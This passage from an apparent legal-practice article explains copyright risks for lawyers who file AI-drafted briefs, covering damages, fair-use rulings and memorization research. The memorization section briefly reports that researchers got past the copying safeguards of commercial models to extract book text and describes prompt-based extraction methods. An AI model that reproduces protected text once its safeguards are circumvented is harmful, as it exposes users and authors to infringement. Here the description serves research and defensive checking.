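A copyright owner can ask for actual damages plus the infringer's profits from the copying. Both are hard to show for a brief, because most firms never sell their briefs and it is difficult to say how much of a legal fee came from a few copied pages.

A copyright owner can instead seek statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. A court may award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, whatever the number of copies. If the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer proves that they did not know they were infringing and had no reason to think so, the court may reduce the award to as little as $200. This reduction is generally unavailable to someone who had access to a published copy with a copyright notice. It is much less clear how that rule would apply to a lawyer who saw only a model's output.

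A copyright owner's remedies depend largely on registration with the US Copyright Office. The owner of an American work must register it before suing, but can do so after the copying. To recover statutory damages and legal costs, however, the owner must have registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing the work.

Hsuanyeh's registration took effect on 30 August, six days after Winston's filing, so Hsuanyeh could claim statutory damages only if its motion counted as published. It is uncertain whether filing a document on a public court docket counts as publication under copyright law, and the settlement also left that question unresolved.

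Few lawyers are likely to register their briefs, so a lawyer who copies one usually risks little money. Commercial publishers have much more reason to register, and Thomson Reuters has registered Westlaw's content. Hsuanyeh complained that even the maximum award of $150,000 would not deter Winston, a firm with over a billion dollars in annual revenue. That may be true, but the same award would hurt a lawyer who practises alone, as would paying the other side's legal costs.

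### The claim that every output infringes

All of this assumes that the owner can point to copied words. Some copyright owners have made much broader claims against AI companies. They argue that a language model is itself a derivative work, because its parameters hold expression extracted from the books and articles it was trained on. They also argue that everything the model writes is an unauthorised derivative work.

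On that theory, a lawyer who filed text written by a model would be copying and distributing an infringing work, even if the filing was a routine request for more time. In principle, any of the many copyright owners whose work was in the training set could sue. The lawyer could plead fair use, and would have a strong argument that the brief took almost nothing from any one author. Owners would also have little reason to pursue individual lawyers while they could sue the AI companies. But if they did sue, the lawyer would need the defence to succeed for each brief.

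Courts have rejected the second part of the claim whenever they have ruled on it directly. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed it in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by authors against Facebook's parent company, because the authors had not identified any output that resembled their books. He also called it "nonsensical" to treat the model itself as an adaptation of those books. Another California judge dismissed a similar claim against OpenAI in February 2024. The first part has had slightly more success. In a case about image generators, Judge William Orrick allowed artists to pursue the theory that a model contains copies of their works.

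That theory would not make an ordinary brief infringing. A lawyer who uses a model through a website does not copy the model, but a firm that downloads one to run on its own computers does. The firm might face an infringement claim if a court held that the model was an infringing copy.

Sidney Stein, the New York judge in charge of the main OpenAI cases, has also considered resemblance. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that in April 2025 he dismissed a news organisation's claims over "abridgments", meaning ChatGPT's summaries of its articles. Six months later he allowed novelists to pursue a claim over detailed plot summaries, including one of *A Game of Thrones*. The difference makes sense because a novelist invents the plot, unlike a reporter covering the news. A summary of a legal treatise is closer to the news summary because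 no one owns the rules and cases it describes.

### Training and fair use, from Bartz to Ross

The two California rulings of June 2025 were about the companies' own copying, not their customers'. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was highly transformative and a fair use. He also found it fair for Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover building a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled with the authors who sued for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. They had not alleged that any infringing text reached users, and Alsup noted that it would be a different case if they had.

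Two days after Alsup, Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey, but mainly because the 13 authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with competing works even if it never copies a sentence. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces too many competing books. The disagreement matters to legal publishers because models can now cheaply imitate writing like their practice guides.

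Thomson Reuters v. Ross was the first of these disputes to reach a federal appeals court, where the copyright owner won. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw, advertised against it, and won over some of its law-firm customers. Brinsa recounts that the court considered the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help people find law. Ross had copied only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each one as a complete work. If other courts agree, a lawyer who pastes a single headnote into a brief has copied a whole work under the third factor.

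The decision is less informative about ChatGPT because Ross's software was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions. On 2 December 2026, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

The OpenAI litigation could settle more, because it concerns a generative model and includes claims about what the model writes. In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of news publishers all asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. OpenAI's figure comes from a party to the case and covers general use, not legal drafting.

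Stein had not ruled by mid-November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The US government supports OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, backed neither side. It argued that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Stein accepts that distinction, OpenAI could win on training and still be liable for some of ChatGPT's output, including text a lawyer has pasted into a brief.

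## How models repeat protected text, and what a lawyer can check

If a model has memorized part of a treatise and repeats it in a brief, the brief can infringe the treatise's copyright without the lawyer knowing. Much of the research on how often models do this comes from A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, and various co-authors, including Cyphert.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) define memorization for lawyers in *The Files Are in the Computer*. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorization happens during training, and the text stays in the model whether or not anyone asks for it. The model regurgitates the text when it outputs a near-exact copy, and this is also extraction if the user was trying to get the copy. For example, a researcher who gives a model the first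 line of a novel and asks for the rest is attempting extraction, while a lawyer who asks for a motion and gets two paragraphs of a treatise has received regurgitated text by accident.

Regurgitation is always copying, but it isn't infringement if the copied material is unprotected, such as a list of the fifty states or a novel whose copyright has expired. An output may also seem familiar without being regurgitated. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of AI-generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. The model had learned what Darth Vader looks like, but it had no such picture to copy. Similarly, a model may write a paragraph that applies a well-known legal test to new facts without copying an existing one.

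### Why repeated text stays in the model

A sentence that appears thousands of times in the training text influences a model's parameters far more than one that appears once. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) list duplication among the few factors known to make memorization more likely, though they stress that nobody fully understands when or why models memorize text.

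This is partly reassuring for legal writing, because the text that lawyers repeat most is boilerplate, statutes and standard tests, which are mostly free to copy. A model is less likely to memorize a brief that sits on one court's docket. A protected passage that many people quote, such as a treatise's classic summary of a doctrine, is more of a concern. A model can memorize it from the quotations, even if the model's developer never had the treatise.

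### What researchers have recovered from models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which Cyphert co-wrote, tested 14 models on 200 books. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the researchers could calculate the probability of each output directly. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50.

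That likelihood is the product of 50 separate probabilities, so it is usually tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 tries. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 tries. They checked this test on books published after the models were trained. Almost nothing counted as memorized except copyright notices and popular quotations, which the models had presumably seen elsewhere.

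Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. Yet it could reproduce less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The model's reproduction rate for random passages from the collection that the books came from was only about 0.6%, an average that hides these differences between books.

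The researchers could also extract more text with longer prompts. They could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. So a lawyer who pastes in several pages of a treatise and asks the model to continue is probably more likely to get the treatise's own words than one who asks for a motion from scratch.

No American court has decided whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only if the work is easy to extract from the model. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the copyright cases.) By that test, a firm that runs Llama 3.1 70B on its own computers probably has a copy of the Harry Potter novel but not of *Sandman Slim*. A German court has held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court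 held that an image generator did not contain copies of its training pictures.

Commercial models come with safeguards against this kind of copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past the safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok continued the text on request. The high figures show that a model can reproduce most of a book, but they aren't typical. The researchers mostly chose books that they knew Llama had memorized, yet most of their experiments on 11 in-copyright books recovered 10% or less.

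In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reporting that commercial models given extra training on some books could then reproduce up to 85–90% of other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, replied that the method behind this figure is invalid. It counts any run of five matching words, while the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that could give away the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and that extra training can bring out text a model memorized earlier. Firms that train a model further on their own documents therefore have reason to be cautious.

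The length of a match can also help a lawyer judge whether a suspicious paragraph was copied. A five-word match means very little, because many motions share phrases like "for the reasons set forth above". Two passages that share forty distinctive words in the same order almost certainly have a common source. But copyright law sets no minimum word count for infringement. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a court that found "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe, and another that refused protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

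### How often it happens in ordinary use

Lawyers who ask a model for a motion are not trying to extract its training data. Lemley and Cooper write that the frequency of unintended regurgitation is "poorly understood" and rarely studied. The most relevant measurement is by Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They collected answers to 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as requests for a tutorial or a travel blog post, from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, then searched ten terabytes of web text for the same wording.

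Depending on the model, an average of 7% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters (about eight words) that already existed online. Some of these were common phrases. Longer matches were much rarer, with about 2.5% of answers containing a match of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000, which is a long paragraph. Human writers given similar tasks usually had no 50-character matches, although the longest copied passages in one category came from people who had plagiarised film reviews.

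If the 0.01% rate held for motions, most lawyers would never receive a copied paragraph that long, but a tool that drafted a million motions would produce about a hundred such paragraphs. The real rate could well be higher, because explanatory writing overlapped with existing text at least three times as much as creative writing did, and much of a brief explains the law. The researchers also checked only against web text that ended in March 2022, so they would have missed copying from anything newer or behind a paywall. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

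There is little research on legal text. *CLaw* (2025) tested models on Chinese statutes and found that they often got the wording wrong, mixing in other provisions or inventing new ones. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) examines memorization when models identify what a case decided. Nobody seems to have published figures for briefs, treatises or law-firm articles. Cyphert's view that infringement is unlikely fits the results from ordinary prompts, but it has not been tested on the documents lawyers write.

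### Why removing a work is not enough

A developer might try to prevent copying by removing the influence of protected works from its model, which is called machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* explains why this can't guarantee that the output won't resemble those works. Nobody can find and delete a single work inside a trained model, so the most thorough method is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch, which is extremely expensive. Even then, the new model can produce something similar by generalising from the remaining data, which may include other copies of the work.

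The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training pictures all have open licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the pictures include people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a developer that removed a treatise from its training data would probably leave in the opinions that quote it and the briefs that borrow from it without attribution.

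Developers can also filter a model's output to block exact matches with known works. But no program can reliably decide whether two texts are "substantially similar" under copyright law, because that judgment depends on the particular works and courts have no formula for it. A lawyer should therefore check a draft even if the software's maker says it has removed or blocked protected works.

### When the lawyer never saw the original

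If two paragraphs from a treatise turn up in a brief, the lawyer may truthfully say that they came from a model. That may be a good answer to a charge of deliberate plagiarism, but it is not a defence to copyright infringement. In 1976 a court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", even though it accepted that he had copied the tune subconsciously.

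Harrison had heard the earlier song, but the lawyer can copy the treatise indirectly without having read it. If the developer copied the treatise to train the model, the model reproduced two paragraphs, and the lawyer pasted them into the brief, then the brief contains a copy of those paragraphs.

The author must still prove that this happened. Independent creation is a defence, so there is no infringement if the model produced the paragraphs without drawing on the treatise. The author would probably point to the training data to show access. This is easier for an article on a public website than for a treatise behind a paywall, because developers often don't disclose what they trained on. A long, distinctive match would make up for much of that uncertainty, since a model is very unlikely to produce a hundred of the author's words by chance.

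The lawyer cannot rule out copying by arguing that a model trained without the treatise would have written the same thing, because that model's training data might still contain copies of the passage. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* calls this kind of reasoning "tempting but incorrect". A difference between the two models' outputs would not prove the author's case either, because even two models trained on the same data can give different answers.

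The developer may share the blame. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce infringing text than when a user has run hundreds of prompts to get it. A lawyer who made an ordinary request for a motion looks much more like the user with simple prompts. However, the lawyer chose to file the motion and would have to defend that choice separately.

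### Bar guidance and vendors' promises

Bar guidance on AI is mostly about risks other than copying. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Smith-Butler (2025), in *Robots, Rules, and Responsibility*, discusses the opinion alongside the rules on competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candour, supervision and fees. Smith-Butler covers copyright infringement separately, with bias and defamation, under "Other Ethical Concerns". The Ontario Bar Association's warning about copied passages is more direct. Cyphert treats ignorance of verbatim copying as a risk in itself, so the careful review that Cyphert recommended in 2021 should presumably cover the source of a draft's language as well as its accuracy.

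Some AI companies promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. Microsoft and OpenAI both announced such promises in 2023. The terms vary and change, but they often exclude free accounts, output that the customer should have known was infringing, and cases where the customer ignored a filter or a citation feature. Some also exclude output that the customer has modified, which is a serious gap for lawyers, who should never file a draft without editing it. The promises cover only legal claims and their costs, so they can't protect a lawyer from a reprimand or stop a judge from striking the brief.

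### Checking a draft

A lawyer can check only the sentences that sound like a particular writer, such as those with an unusual metaphor, a neat account of a disagreement between courts, or a long string citation with notes. Most other sentences don't need checking, and searching for them all would take too long. The lawyer can put eight or ten consecutive words in quotation marks and search for them on the web, then in a legal database that includes briefs and treatises. Trying two or three phrases from the same paragraph helps because models often reproduce memorized text with small changes. Finding nothing is reassuring but doesn't prove that the passage is new.

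Asking the model where a passage came from is much less reliable, because it has no record of which training document a sentence came from and may invent a source. Checking the documents the model was given is more useful. Many legal tools search for documents and add them to the prompt, and lawyers also upload documents. A model can copy from these even if it has memorized nothing.

If a passage matches, crediting its author fixes the plagiarism but not the infringement. Rewriting the passage can fix that too, but only if the new version no longer follows the original's expression. Lemley and Cooper quote a 1947 appeals court's statement that infringement includes copying with alterations "to disguise the piracy", so changing a few words or asking the model for a paraphrase may not be enough. It is safer to set the passage aside, read the authorities it relies on, and write the argument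 from those. Asking the model for original wording at the start helps a little. Aerni and colleagues found that prompts encouraging creativity reduced overlap on average but did not prevent the occasional very long copy.

### A motion with three borrowed passages

Suppose a lawyer in federal court asks a model to draft a motion to exclude the other side's damages expert. The lawyer searches for phrases from the draft and finds three passages that match earlier documents.

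One is the standard test for expert testimony from Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which matches thousands of documents. The lawyer can keep it and cite the rule, because nobody owns the rule's text and, as MSBA points out, lawyers are expected to reuse standard language. The main risk is that the wording is out of date. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. A model may reproduce the older version because it appears in far more documents, so the lawyer should compare the passage with the current rule word for word.

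Another is a 90-word paragraph, almost identical to one in an article on a law firm's website, about experts who rely on a company's own sales forecasts. This resembles what Peter Cannon did on a larger scale, except that this lawyer didn't know about the article before the search. The best solution is to read the cases the article discusses and write a new paragraph, citing the article if the analysis still depends on it. The lawyer could also quote the most useful sentence and credit the authors, which would probably be fair use. Adding a citation without quotation marks would still suggest that the words were the lawyer's own.

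The last match is four paragraphs of argument from a brief that another firm filed in an unrelated case. The Copyright Office's online catalogue shows that the firm registered the brief last year. This copying would probably be acceptable under the North Carolina and New York City bar opinions, but they have no bearing on copyright. Because the firm registered the brief before the copying, the owner could seek statutory damages and legal costs. Under the reasoning in Newegg, the purpose of the copying would count heavily against the lawyer. The lawyer should get written permission from the copyright owner or delete the four paragraphs and rebuild the argument from the cases. The lawyer should do the same even if the brief were unregistered, because the owner could still register it and sue, though probably for less money.

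A lawyer who finds these matches and files the draft unchanged is copying knowingly, which is what the Iowa court punished, and could face the higher damages for wilful infringement. Avoiding the search may not protect the lawyer, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Searching for a few phrases also adds little work, since the lawyer already has to go through the draft to verify its citations.
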